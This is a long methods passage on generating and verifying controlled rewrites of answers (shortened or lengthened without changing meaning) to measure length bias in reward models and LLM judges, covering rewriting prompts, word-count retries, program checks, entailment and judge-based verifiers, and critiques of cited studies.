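1. A language model decides whether the trait is present in each answer and copies out up to five short phrases as evidence. Each phrase can have at most five words. The researchers keep only traits that are clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other.
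2. The rewriter receives the phrases and makes a small edit around them. Its instructions forbid correcting mistakes or adding facts, and it can decline if no suitable edit is possible. When removing a trait, it may edit beyond the marked phrases if the trait would otherwise remain.

He and colleagues compared this method with direct rewriting, which skips the first stage, and with random edits. They used 50 pairs of answers and had two language models rate the rewrites from 1 to 10. A high rating meant the rewrite changed the intended trait and little else.

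| Method | Adding, rated by GPT-5-mini | Removing, rated by GPT-5-mini | Adding, rated by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, rated by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |
| Direct rewriting | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided rewriting | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |

The first stage helped mainly with removing traits, perhaps because a trait can be spread across an answer and a rewriter without guidance may miss part of it or cut too much. GPT-5-mini both wrote and rated the rewrites, but GPT-4.1-mini ranked the methods in the same order.

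These ratings are not evidence about length edits. The traits were behaviours such as giving a direct answer before any context, or asking which kind of wave the user meant, and the rewriter was supposed to keep length, among other things, unchanged. The ratings also don't show that the marked phrases caused the improvement. The first stage discards unclear traits, which probably leaves easier edits.

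Highly rated rewrites can also contain small errors. In one example, the rewriter was meant to add the source of the information to the answer "FM system", but its rewrite, "According to the statement, FM systems", also corrects the singular to a plural. In another, it made an answer more direct by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The original was muddled and seemed to say that cattle have wings, so the addition also made it clearer. The reward rose from 0.297 to 3.031, and directness may not explain all of the increase.

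The method would need changes to work for length. Five phrases of five words cover at most 25 words, but shortening A to A′ removes 142. Padding is usually spread throughout an answer, while the claims are few and easy to list, so it makes more sense to mark what the rewriter must keep. For the bread answer, the first stage would list A's six claims with their conditions, and the second would give the rewriter the list and the answer.

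### Getting the length right

Rewriters often miss the requested length, especially when the text is short. Huang and colleagues suggested an increase of about 10%, but the average increase ranged from 3.3% to 45.3% across 12 collections of passages, six of which are shown in the table.

| Collection | Average words before | Average words after | Words added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 54.0 | 78.5 | 24.5 | 45.3% |
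| MS MARCO | 59.1 | 82.0 | 22.9 | 38.7% |
| FEVER | 99.4 | 118.7 | 19.3 | 19.4% |
| Touché-2020 | 167.2 | 172.7 | 5.5 | 3.3% |
| SciFact | 209.4 | 230.2 | 20.8 | 9.9% |
| NFCorpus | 227.6 | 249.3 | 21.7 | 9.5% |

In nine of the 12 collections, the rewriter added between 17 and 25 words on average, however long the passages were. It seems to have added roughly a sentence instead of a percentage of the passage's length. That comes to about 10% of a 210-word passage but over 40% of a 54-word one. Huang and colleagues needed the rewrites only to be longer than the originals, so the overshoot did little harm to their experiment, but it would matter much more to someone trying to match A′ to B.

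Rewriting can also change a text's length unintentionally. Huang and colleagues compared their passages with another team's earlier model-written versions of the same originals, which were designed to preserve meaning. Those versions were shorter than the originals on average in 11 of the 12 collections, by up to 19.3%.

Large increases in length may be easier to achieve, at least on average. Fein and colleagues asked for solutions at least two to three times as long, and the average rose from 171 words to 477, a factor of 2.8. But the target was very loose, and many individual rewrites may still have been far too long or too short. Both studies used small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, so stronger models may well do better.

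A more reliable approach is to measure every draft and try again when the length is wrong:

1. Set a range in words, such as 60 to 70 for A′, instead of a percentage.
2. Count the words in every draft with the same program.
3. If a draft falls outside the range, give the rewriter its word count and ask for a new version of the original answer. Revising the failed draft could carry over any changes to the meaning.
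4. Stop after a fixed number of attempts and record the failure.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success within k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of producing the right length, and each answer gets at most three attempts, 93.6% of answers get a rewrite of the right length, and the average over all answers is 1.56 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice they are not, because some answers are hard to shorten on every attempt.

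Those failures can bias the results. Rewriting is more likely to fail on an answer full of necessary detail than on a padded one like A, so results from the remaining rewrites may apply only to padded answers. Researchers should report how many answers failed and how these differed from the rest. They should also choose between drafts without looking at the reward, since keeping the highest-scoring draft would bias the data toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

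### Choosing a rewriter and estimating the cost

The rewriter should follow detailed instructions well, but its writing style also matters. Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically favour or penalise text that resembles the writing of particular language models. If GPT-4o shortens an answer that Llama wrote, the reward model's score may change because of the new style as well as the new length.

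Fein and colleagues reduced this problem in their length test by using the same Llama model to write the original solutions and to lengthen them. That is impossible when people wrote the answers or when the dataset doesn't identify the model. The alternative is to pass both versions through the same rewriter. Either way, switching rewriters partway through a dataset would add another difference between the pairs.

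Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid 0.12 cents per rewrite with GPT-4o. At that price, the roughly 945,000 rewrites that Kim and colleagues produced would cost around $1,130, but they probably paid less because they used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Failed attempts and discarded rewrites raise the price. If c is the cost of one attempt, a the average number of attempts per rewrite and s the share of rewrites that pass later checks, then

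$$\text{cost per usable rewrite} = \frac{c \times a}{s}$$

The share that passes can be small. To build training data for one reward model, He and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each superficial trait they had found. They kept 775 pairs, which is about 26% of the 3,000 they started with if they used all six traits listed for that model. With c = 0.12 cents, a = 1.56 and s = 0.26, a usable rewrite costs about 0.7 cents, and 10,000 of them cost about $72.

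Human judgement costs far more than generating rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgement, so three votes on each of 100 pairs cost about $300 per trait. It therefore makes sense to generate spare rewrites and discard the doubtful ones before asking people to compare the rest.

### A prompt for each direction

The two prompts below are untested and do not come from the studies above. Both need a list of claims, which a separate request can produce: "List every statement in this answer that could change what the reader does or believes about the question. Include its conditions, numbers and degree of certainty." A person should check the lists for a sample of answers before generating the full set.

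The prompts let the rewriter decline, an option taken from He and colleagues, so that it doesn't have to drop or invent claims to reach an impossible length. They also require it to preserve tone and format, so with the shortening prompt, A′ would keep A's "Great question!", even though it takes up two words.

For shortening:

> Rewrite the answer below in {minimum} to {maximum} words. Keep every claim on the list, with the same conditions, numbers and degree of certainty. Save words only by cutting repetition, filler and wordy phrasing.
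>
> Keep the order, format and tone of the original. If it opens or closes with a friendly remark, keep a short version of that remark. Do not add anything, and do not correct mistakes of fact, spelling or grammar.
>
> If you cannot keep every claim within the word limit, reply only with IMPOSSIBLE. Otherwise, reply only with the new answer.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer: {answer}
>
> Claims: {claims}

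For lengthening:

> Rewrite the answer below in {minimum} to {maximum} words without giving the reader any new information. Keep every claim on the list, with the same conditions, numbers and degree of certainty. Add words only by using fuller phrasing, linking sentences and restating claims on the list. Spread the extra words evenly through the answer.
>
> Do not add facts, reasons, examples, advice, warnings or praise. Keep the order, format and tone of the original, and do not introduce lists, headings or bold text. Do not correct mistakes of fact, spelling or grammar.
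>
> If you cannot reach the minimum length without adding information, reply only with IMPOSSIBLE. Otherwise, reply only with the new answer.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer: {answer}
>
> Claims: {claims}

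## Checking rewrites by program

A program can count and compare parts of the text before anyone judges whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. These checks take very little compute and give the same result every time. A sensible order is to check length first, then the content that has to match exactly, and then form. The program should run every check on every draft, even after one fails, so that the researcher can see which problems are common.

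### Length

A program can measure length in words, characters or tokens, and the choice can matter. A web address is one word but may take dozens of tokens, and Chinese text has no spaces between words. Words are the easiest unit to specify in a prompt. Tokens are better for the final check because reward models process text as tokens. Models split text differently, so the program should use the tokenizer of the reward model under study.

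Reward models also have a limit on input length. Kim and colleagues truncated the inputs to their reward models at 512 tokens during training. Under this limit, a 100-token prompt leaves room for only the first 412 tokens of an answer. Padding in the last 38 tokens of a 450-token answer therefore can't affect the score, however strong the model's length bias.

Kim and colleagues based the boundaries of their five length bins on the spread of lengths in their data.

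| Bin | Tokens | Longest answer divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1 to 41 | About 40 |
| Short | 41 to 98 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 98 to 204 | 2.1 |
| Long | 204 to 377 | 1.8 |
| Very long | 377 to 5,220 | 13.8 |

Even in the three middle bins, one answer can be about twice as long as another and still count as equal in length. A 45-token version of A would count as matching B, which has about 80 tokens, but answers of 97 and 99 tokens count as different lengths. Kim and colleagues defend the wide top bin by noting that only about 5.6% of answers exceed 512 tokens, but this doesn't justify the width of the middle bins. This matters because they attribute any preference between answers in the same bin to content.

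A ratio is more precise. To match A′ to B within 10%, the program accepts a draft if

$$\frac{1}{1.1} \le \frac{\text{length}(A')}{\text{length}(B)} \le 1.1$$

If B has 80 tokens, A′ can have 73 to 88. If the aim is to measure the effect of length by comparing A with A′, the program should instead require their lengths to differ by some minimum, such as a factor of two.

### Content that has to match exactly

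Final answers in mathematics are the easiest content to compare, and developers already use programs to check them when training reasoning models. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of the errors that automatic checkers make and find that rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer but often reject a correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), for example, one such checker accepted almost no wrong answers on four datasets but recognised only 86% to 95% of the correct ones. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, so these figures include its mistakes.

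Many false rejections come from differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) gives as examples "f(x)=2x" written with or without spaces and infinity written with or without a plus sign. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, four set-ups of common checkers were tested on the same set of mathematically identical rewrites and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a sensible compromise, which is to compare the answers as text first and use a mathematical parser only if they differ.

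Comparisons can also be too loose. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of 0.01% would allow. For a rewrite, the reference should be the original's final answer, even if it is wrong, because correcting a mistake changes the content.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, extend this approach to whole documents. For recipes, their program extracts the ingredients, quantities, units, steps and tips and compares them part by part. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal, but lowers the score sharply if 200 g becomes 800 g. General measures of text similarity explained at most 25% of the variation in such scores. Laban and colleagues use their own programs as the standard, so this figure can't show which measure is right. But changing 200 g to 800 g alters only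 one character, so a general measure could easily miss it.

Their results also suggest that rewrites need checking. When GPT-4o edited a document and then reversed the edit, the result averaged 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the original. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 96.8. These documents were thousands of tokens long and the edits were complex, so errors should be rarer when a model shortens a single answer.

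The table lists other content that a program can compare, with a typical mistake in each direction.

| Content | What the program compares | False alarm | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | Values, after converting units | "A dozen" for "12" | "At least 3" becomes "at most 3" |
| Names | Capitalised words | "The US" for "the United States" | Two people swap roles |
| Dates | Dates in one standard format | "Christmas Day" for "25 December" | A date moves to another event |
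| Links | The full address | "http" becomes "https" | A link moves to another claim |
| Quotations | The text between quotation marks | A corrected spelling of a name | The wrong person gets the credit |
| Negations | How often "not", "no" and "never" occur | "Avoid" for "do not use" | "Not" moves to another clause |

Some false alarms are easy to prevent. If the program converts number words to digits before comparing, "twelve" matches "12". Others need a growing list of exceptions, so a rewrite that fails a name or negation check should go to a person or a model for review instead of being rejected.

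For code, the program should run the same tests on the original and the rewrite. Passing these tests doesn't prove the two behave alike, because tests cover only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests. Pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, so the original tests had accepted many faulty programs.

### Form

Simple counts can detect many changes in style. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. A program can compare these counts, and the numbers of headings and list items, before and after rewriting. A has two exclamation marks and A′ has none, so the program would rightly flag a change in tone.

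Rewrites meant to change only layout should get an exact check, because layout alone may affect a judge's score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges keep their scores when only blank lines, spaces or indentation change. On two of the three benchmarks that included these tests, the judges did worse on layout changes than on paraphrases or changes of length. However, the study used only ten samples per benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini made the layout changes, so it could have altered some words too. A program can rule out altered words by removing all spaces and line breaks from both versions and checking that the remaining text is identical.

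The two answers in a pair should also have the same format. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that the maths section of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, put the final answer in a box in every correct solution and under a heading in every wrong one. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from 95% to 73%. Rewriting only one answer in each pair could create a similar artefact.

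The program should also look for failures in the writing process:

- **Truncation:** The rewriter may run out of tokens before it finishes. The service that runs the model usually reports this, and a missing full stop or an unclosed code block is another sign.
- **Leftover phrases:** The rewriter may add an introduction such as "Here is the longer version". Wu and colleagues told their paraphrasing model not to do this, but a program should search for such phrases anyway. It should also count replies of IMPOSSIBLE as refusals if the prompt allows them.
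- **Near-duplicates:** Several rewrites of one answer may be almost the same, so that a single edit counts several times in the results. Kim and colleagues, for example, made about nine content-fixed rewrites per pair and classified each pair by majority.

To find near-duplicates, the program can list every sequence of five consecutive words in each rewrite. If S and T are the sets of sequences from two rewrites, their overlap is

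$$J = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

A value of 1 means the two texts share every sequence, and 0 means they share none. A pair with a value above 0.8, for example, could count as duplicates, although the best threshold depends on the data.

### Four rewrites of the bread answer

Each rewrite below is a version of A′ with one change. The program compares each one with A, which gives the time limit as "three days" and contains one negation, in "no need to wait". The permitted length is 60 to 70 words.

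| Change to A′ | Words | Number compared as text | Number compared by value | Negations | Does it keep A's meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 days" replaces "three days" | 65 | Fail | Pass | 2, flagged | Yes |
| "Five days" replaces "three days" | 65 | Fail | Fail | 2, flagged | No |
| Adds "Wrap the slices in foil." | 70 | Pass | Pass | 2, flagged | No |
| Drops "that you will eat soon" | 60 | Pass | Pass | 2, flagged | No |

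All four have an acceptable length. Comparing numbers by value passes the sound rewrite and catches the one with the wrong time limit, but it would accept "three weeks" unless it also compared units. The negation check is useless here because it flags every rewrite. A′ has "doesn't dry out" where A has "stop the loaf from drying out", which means the same thing.

The number check doesn't catch the added advice about foil or the dropped condition. A list of words that don't occur in A would include "wrap" and "foil", but also harmless words such as "only" and "frozen". To catch the dropped condition, the program could require a keyword for each claim, such as "soon" for the loaf at room temperature, but it would then wrongly reject "a loaf for today and tomorrow". Added claims and dropped conditions are among the most likely errors in a length rewrite, so passing these checks is weak evidence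 that the meaning has stayed the same.

### Edits that follow fixed rules

A program can also make the edit itself. The result is more predictable than a model's rewrite, and for some edits the researcher can prove that a particular property stays the same.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses a rule-based program to damage good answers and tests whether an LLM judge still prefers the originals. The program changes numbers, deletes names, drops or reorders sentences, or pads an answer by repeating its own sentences. The judge, a small Qwen model, preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 judgements in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Each set of 40 judgements covers only ten answers, so these percentages are very rough. If the published formula is right, the program added only one sentence to each answer, which is a mild test of length bias.

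A researcher can also use rules like these to test the checks, for example by changing one number in each of 100 sound rewrites and counting how many of the changes the program catches.

*reWordBench* applies 28 kinds of edit to prompts and answers from RewardBench. Some use fixed templates to preserve meaning. Others, such as paraphrasing with a language model, come with no such guarantee. Three of the rule-based edits change length:

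- **Meaningless padding:** The program adds "and true is true" or "and false is not true" five times to the prompt and to both answers. Nine of the ten reward models and judges lost at most 7 percentage points of accuracy, and the tenth improved.
- **Shorter code:** The program shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces, which doesn't affect what the code does. One model's accuracy fell from 80% to 62%, but the others lost at most 9 points.
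- **Code that never runs:** The program adds the wrong solution after the end of the correct one, and the correct solution after the end of the wrong one. The added code has no effect, but one model's accuracy fell from 93% to 15%.

Wu and colleagues recognise that an edit can preserve an answer's meaning and still make the answer worse, for example by making code harder to read, so they usually edit both answers in the same way and check whether the model still ranks them correctly. This is a good test of robustness, but it can't measure a preference for length because both answers change in length together.

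Rules also can't replace a rewriter for ordinary prose. A program can delete "Great question!" from A or repeat one of A's sentences, but it can't condense A into A′.

### Reporting how many rewrites pass

The share of rewrites that survive depends on every stage. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, a system that generates tests for LLM judges, calculate the share of valid tests as

$$P(\text{valid}) = P(\text{suitable}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{suitable}) \times P(\text{applies} \mid \text{suitable, carried out})$$

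A test must fit what the judge is supposed to measure, the rewritten answer must make the intended edit, and the expected effect on the score must hold for that answer. A program can help check the edit, for example by confirming that the answer has become longer. It can't settle whether the expected effect holds, because a longer answer with the same claims may deserve a lower score if it is tedious to read.

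The same multiplication works for a series of checks. If 80% of drafts have the right length, 90% of those pass the content checks and 95% of the remainder pass the form checks, then 68.4% of drafts pass all three. Kim and colleagues kept over 99% of their content-fixed rewrites and about 99% of their length-fixed ones after filtering. These high rates could mean the rewrites were very good or the filter was lenient.

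An overall pass rate can also hide which answers were discarded. Suppose a rewriter preserves each number with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A rewrite of an answer with two numbers then passes 96% of the time, but one with 20 numbers passes only 67% of the time. Technical answers tend to contain more numbers, so discarding the failures leaves too few of them in the dataset. Researchers should report pass rates by topic and original length.

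| Topic | Original length | Rewrites | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | Under 200 tokens | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Everyday advice | 200 tokens or more | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| Technical instructions | Under 200 tokens | 250 | 175 | 70% |
| Technical instructions | 200 tokens or more | 250 | 100 | 40% |

Suppose extra length raises the reward by 1.4 points for everyday advice and 0.4 for technical instructions, and the two groups are the same size. The true average is 0.9, but the average among rewrites that passed is 1.03 because advice rewrites passed more often. Dividing each rewrite's weight by its group's pass rate brings the average back to 0.9. This correction assumes that, within each group, answers whose rewrites failed are similar to those whose rewrites passed.

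Someone should also read a sample of the failures, because the checks may be wrong. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most often they were wrongly rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. If sound rewrites keep failing for reasons like these, the researcher should correct the rule and rerun the checks on the same drafts, because asking the rewriter for new drafts would only favour answers that suit the faulty rule.

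## Checking that the meaning has stayed the same

Simple programs can't reliably detect that a rewrite has added advice about wrapping bread in foil, or has dropped the condition that a loaf is for eating soon. Detecting such changes requires a verifier, a model that checks whether a rewrite means the same as its original. A verifier can mistakenly accept a rewrite that changes the meaning or reject one that preserves it, and the risk of each mistake depends on how the verifier compares the texts.

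### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. A researcher can accept every rewrite whose similarity to the original is above a threshold, such as 0.9. This is fast and takes little compute, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that such scores mainly reflect topic and can miss negation.

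Similarity scores can miss false facts. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) compared correct answers with versions in which only the key fact was different. Across 1,000 pairs, the average similarity was 0.91, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept a typical false version.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check that a working AI agent system uses to detect changes in the meaning of rewritten instructions. The check accepted all 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, above the threshold of 0.60. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The scores were least useful for detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should"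 in place of "must".

Word overlap is an unreliable check on meaning because reversing an instruction may take one new word, while restating it faithfully may replace nearly all of its words. In Frias's examples, the word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements, on a scale from 0 to 1. Length rewrites have the same problem. A′ leaves out more than two thirds of A's words but keeps the six claims, while changing "three days" to "five days" replaces only one word and makes the advice wrong.

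Frias's test sets were small, and the best embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both kept the same amount of the original wording. But real rewrites vary in how much wording they keep, and switching to one of those models did not fix the check.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two answers as semantically equivalent when each entails the other:

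$$r_i \equiv r_j \iff (r_i \Rightarrow r_j) \land (r_j \Rightarrow r_i)$$

Researchers often test whether a rewrite has kept the original meaning with a natural language inference model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *Propaganda AI* uses GPT-4o-mini for this test instead.

Testing both directions helps to detect an error and identify it. The table shows the correct results for versions of A′, counting only the six claims about bread.

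| Change to A′ | Does A entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail A? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Adds "Wrap the slices in foil." | No | Yes |
| Drops the advice to toast the slices from frozen | Yes | No |
| Drops "that you will eat soon" | No | Yes |
| "Five days" replaces "three days" | No | No |

Dropping a condition makes the rewrite stronger than A, just as adding a claim does, because advice for every loaf covers more cases than advice for a loaf that someone will eat soon. Testing only whether the rewrite entails A would miss both errors. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses a one-way test to grade answers against a reference, where tolerating extra context is an advantage.

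Entailment models often give the wrong result when texts differ in length. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers, such as "It is Paris.", with longer ones that gave the same fact in a full sentence. The entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. A verifier that relied on these models would reject many length rewrites that preserve the meaning.

Entailment models also accept claims they should reject. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes cases in which a model treated an accusation as a fact, or an anticipated event as one that had happened. High word overlap could produce a high entailment score even for a meaningless sentence. A rewrite that changes "may" to "will" could pass an entailment check for similar reasons.

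Frias tried an entailment model as a replacement for the embedding check and measured how often it ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.83 on the first set of examples but 0.53 on a set written in a separate session. The second score is imprecise (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71), but it gives no reason to trust the model on new text.

### An LLM judge with a rubric

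A researcher can also give a language model a rubric and ask it how similar the two texts are in meaning. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested seven models this way. They altered one sentence in a Wikipedia passage by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Each model then scored the altered passage's similarity to the original from 0 to 100.

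All seven models gave higher scores to longer passages, in which the altered sentence was a smaller part of the whole. If a passage needed at least 90 points to be accepted, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass 99% of the passages of 15 to 19 sentences that contained a negated sentence, and GPT-4o would pass 16%.

Overall similarity is the wrong thing to measure, because one reversed sentence is enough to spoil a rewrite. A passage with one wrong sentence in 19 is still very similar to the original, and Aksoy and colleagues do not call the high scores mistakes.

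The scores also depend on how the rubric is worded. Gemma 4, an open model, gave passages with a negated sentence an average score of 81 under a rubric that rewarded shared topics and 64 under one that reserved the top level for complete equivalence. Even under the stricter rubric, Gemma gave the top level to 75% of the passages in which "and" and "or" had been swapped.

LLM judges have particular trouble with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single known error. They measured how often each of eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the sound one. The designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Rewording the prompt or having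 the judge vote several times didn't make the judge usable for finding omissions in single notes.

These judges had to compare a note with the transcript of a consultation, which is harder than comparing two short answers. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original and an edited copy and asked which lines were missing. The best of the 14 models scored 71% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and all three scored at least 86%. The texts were long and newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that judges will overlook errors in shortened answers more often than in lengthened ones.

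### Checking one claim at a time

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether the note contained each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound notes. A single prompt for the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note restated the missing fact.

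Checking the original answer's claims against the rewrite finds omissions, and checking the rewrite's claims against the original finds additions. Both checks are necessary whether the rewrite is longer or shorter, since a shortened answer can drop a condition and so make a broader claim than the original did. Short answers should be easier to check because they have fewer claims to list.

Each check can use a prompt like this one, which is untested:

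> Does the text below make this claim, with the same conditions, numbers and degree of certainty? Reply YES, NO or CHANGED, and copy the words that support your decision.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Text: {text}
>
> Claim: {claim}

A program can then confirm that the copied words really occur in the text.

Judges are fairly accurate on single claims but less likely to get every claim in an answer right. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), an LLM judge assessed 500 individual facts with 92% accuracy for short answers and 94% for long ones. The rules allowed an answer to contain more or less than the reference, so a strict test of equivalence might give lower figures. If a judge has an independent 94% chance of being right about each claim, it will be right about all six claims in A only 69% of the time. A single NO should therefore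 lead to a second check instead of automatic rejection.

It's also better not to extract claims from both texts and match the two lists by program. Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma break each passage into short statements and counted exact matches. Even pairs of identical passages averaged only 58 out of 100, because Gemma worded the statements differently each time. For one passage, it used "the half-built sloop" as the subject the first time and the ship's name, "Stork", the second.

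### Length as a clue to meaning

A verifier can itself have a length bias. In 2021, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, studied models that decide whether two texts match in meaning. They measured the relative difference in length as

$$\Delta = \frac{|L_1 - L_2|}{\min(L_1, L_2)}$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of words. In all four of their datasets, matches were rarer among pairs with large differences. In a test set of question pairs, for example, 41% of the pairs with the smallest differences were matches, compared with 24% of those with the largest.

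The models had learned this pattern. When Jiang and colleagues removed it from the test data, performance fell in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The drop was small for BERT, the strongest model, whose accuracy on the question pairs fell from 83.5% to 82.6%. Models also recognised fewer true matches as the difference in length grew.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the bias with two texts about Microsoft buying the startup Maluuba, which they treat as equivalent but one model classified as different. Only the longer text names the company's founders, so the model was right under strict semantic equivalence. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from labels that ignore extra details.

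A has 207 words and A′ has 65, so Δ is about 2.2. A verifier that treats a large Δ as a sign of changed meaning would tend to reject such pairs even when the rewrite preserves the meaning. The remaining rewrites would mostly be those with small changes in length, which are the least useful for measuring length bias.

### What the filter of Kim and colleagues checks

Kim and colleagues' verifier was a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and gives the pair one score. They trained it on the same collection of about 945,000 rewrites that it later filtered. They took the labels from the rewriting instructions, so every content-fixed rewrite counted as equivalent to its original and every length-fixed rewrite counted as different.

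They set aside 5% of the pairs for validation and trained on the rest. The filter kept a content-fixed rewrite if its estimated probability of equivalence was at least 0.5, and a length-fixed rewrite if that probability was below 0.5. About 99% of each kind passed.

Kim and colleagues present this step as a check on whether the rewrites preserved or changed the meaning as intended. Their description supports a different interpretation, which they do not offer themselves. The filter mainly checks which kind of instruction produced a rewrite, for three reasons:

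- **The labels contain the rewriter's mistakes.** If a content-fixed rewrite adds a claim, its label still says that it is equivalent, so training teaches the filter to accept it.
- **The filter had already seen most of the answers.** It trained on 95% of the pairs for up to three passes, so it is not surprising that it later agreed with their labels.
- **Length may give the label away.** Content-fixed rewrites are supposed to differ from their originals in length, and length-fixed rewrites are not. A model could separate the two groups well by treating a difference in length as a sign of equivalence, the opposite of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found.

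The samples about Billy Joel show how unreliable the labels can be. A content-fixed rewrite that used redundant sentences adds a remark about his "enduring popularity and influence", and a length-fixed rewrite that used elaboration adds almost the same remark. The first rewrite is labeled equivalent and the second different. The first label is wrong, but the second is right because that rewrite also adds song titles.

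The filter may still have caught some real errors, because a model trained on mostly correct labels can flag a content-fixed rewrite that looks like a typical change of fact. But the 99% pass rate measures agreement with the instructions, and the share of rewrites that kept the original meaning could be much lower. A few hundred pairs labeled by human readers would give a better estimate of that share. Kim and colleagues don't mention such a test in their description of the filter.

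The filter also could not process long pairs in full, because its limit of 512 tokens covered the prompt and both answers together. With a prompt of 50 tokens, an original of 400 and a rewrite of 150, at least 88 tokens don't fit. Kim and colleagues' setting shortens the longest part of the input first, so it would probably cut the end of the original. The filter could not then detect that the rewrite had dropped a claim from that ending, and a claim that the rewrite had kept might look like an addition.

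Two answers from the longest length bin, which starts at 377 tokens, total at least 754 tokens even without the prompt. The filter therefore never processed both an answer from this bin and its length-fixed rewrite in full.

### A longer version that adds claims

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe no check on whether GPT-4o changed only the length of the answers it rewrote. Comparing claims would have caught the changes in their sample answers about exercise. The table compares the two answers part by part.

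| Short answer | Longer version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exercise | Consistent activity, particularly jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes daily | Adds two examples and a minimum time |
| Improves cardiovascular health | May enhance the cardiovascular system | Less certain |
| Strengthens muscles | Strengthens muscles through resistance training | Adds a specific kind of exercise |
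| Reduces stress | Notably reduces levels of cortisol associated with stress | Adds a hormone and a claim about the size of the effect |

Every part of the answer changed in meaning. The example doesn't show how common such changes were in the rest of the data, but a single check of the longer version's claims against the short answer would have caught this one.

### Testing a verifier before using it

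A researcher can find out how well a verifier works by giving it rewrites with known errors:

1. **Collect sound rewrites.** Have people confirm that a few hundred rewrites preserve the meaning. Include different topics and both small and large changes in length.
2. **Seed errors.** Put one error into each of half the rewrites. Use added claims, dropped claims, dropped conditions, changed numbers, reversed negations and changes in certainty. Then check that each error is real. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, often because the fact was still there.
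3. **Vary the wording.** Some sound rewrites should keep most of the original's words and others few, and the same should hold for the faulty ones. Otherwise, the test may reward a verifier for measuring how much the wording changed.
4. **Use another model family.** The verifier should not come from the same family as the rewriter, which might overlook its own typical changes. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording questions, at least separates the two roles, with a stronger model than the rewriter judging each pair three times. These checks exposed two faults in the tool.
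5. **Compare some answers with themselves.** A verifier that rejects identical texts is too unreliable to use.
6. **Set the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another.** Different people should write the two parts. One of Frias's attempted repairs had a balanced accuracy of 75% on the examples used to develop it, but only 53% on separately written ones.

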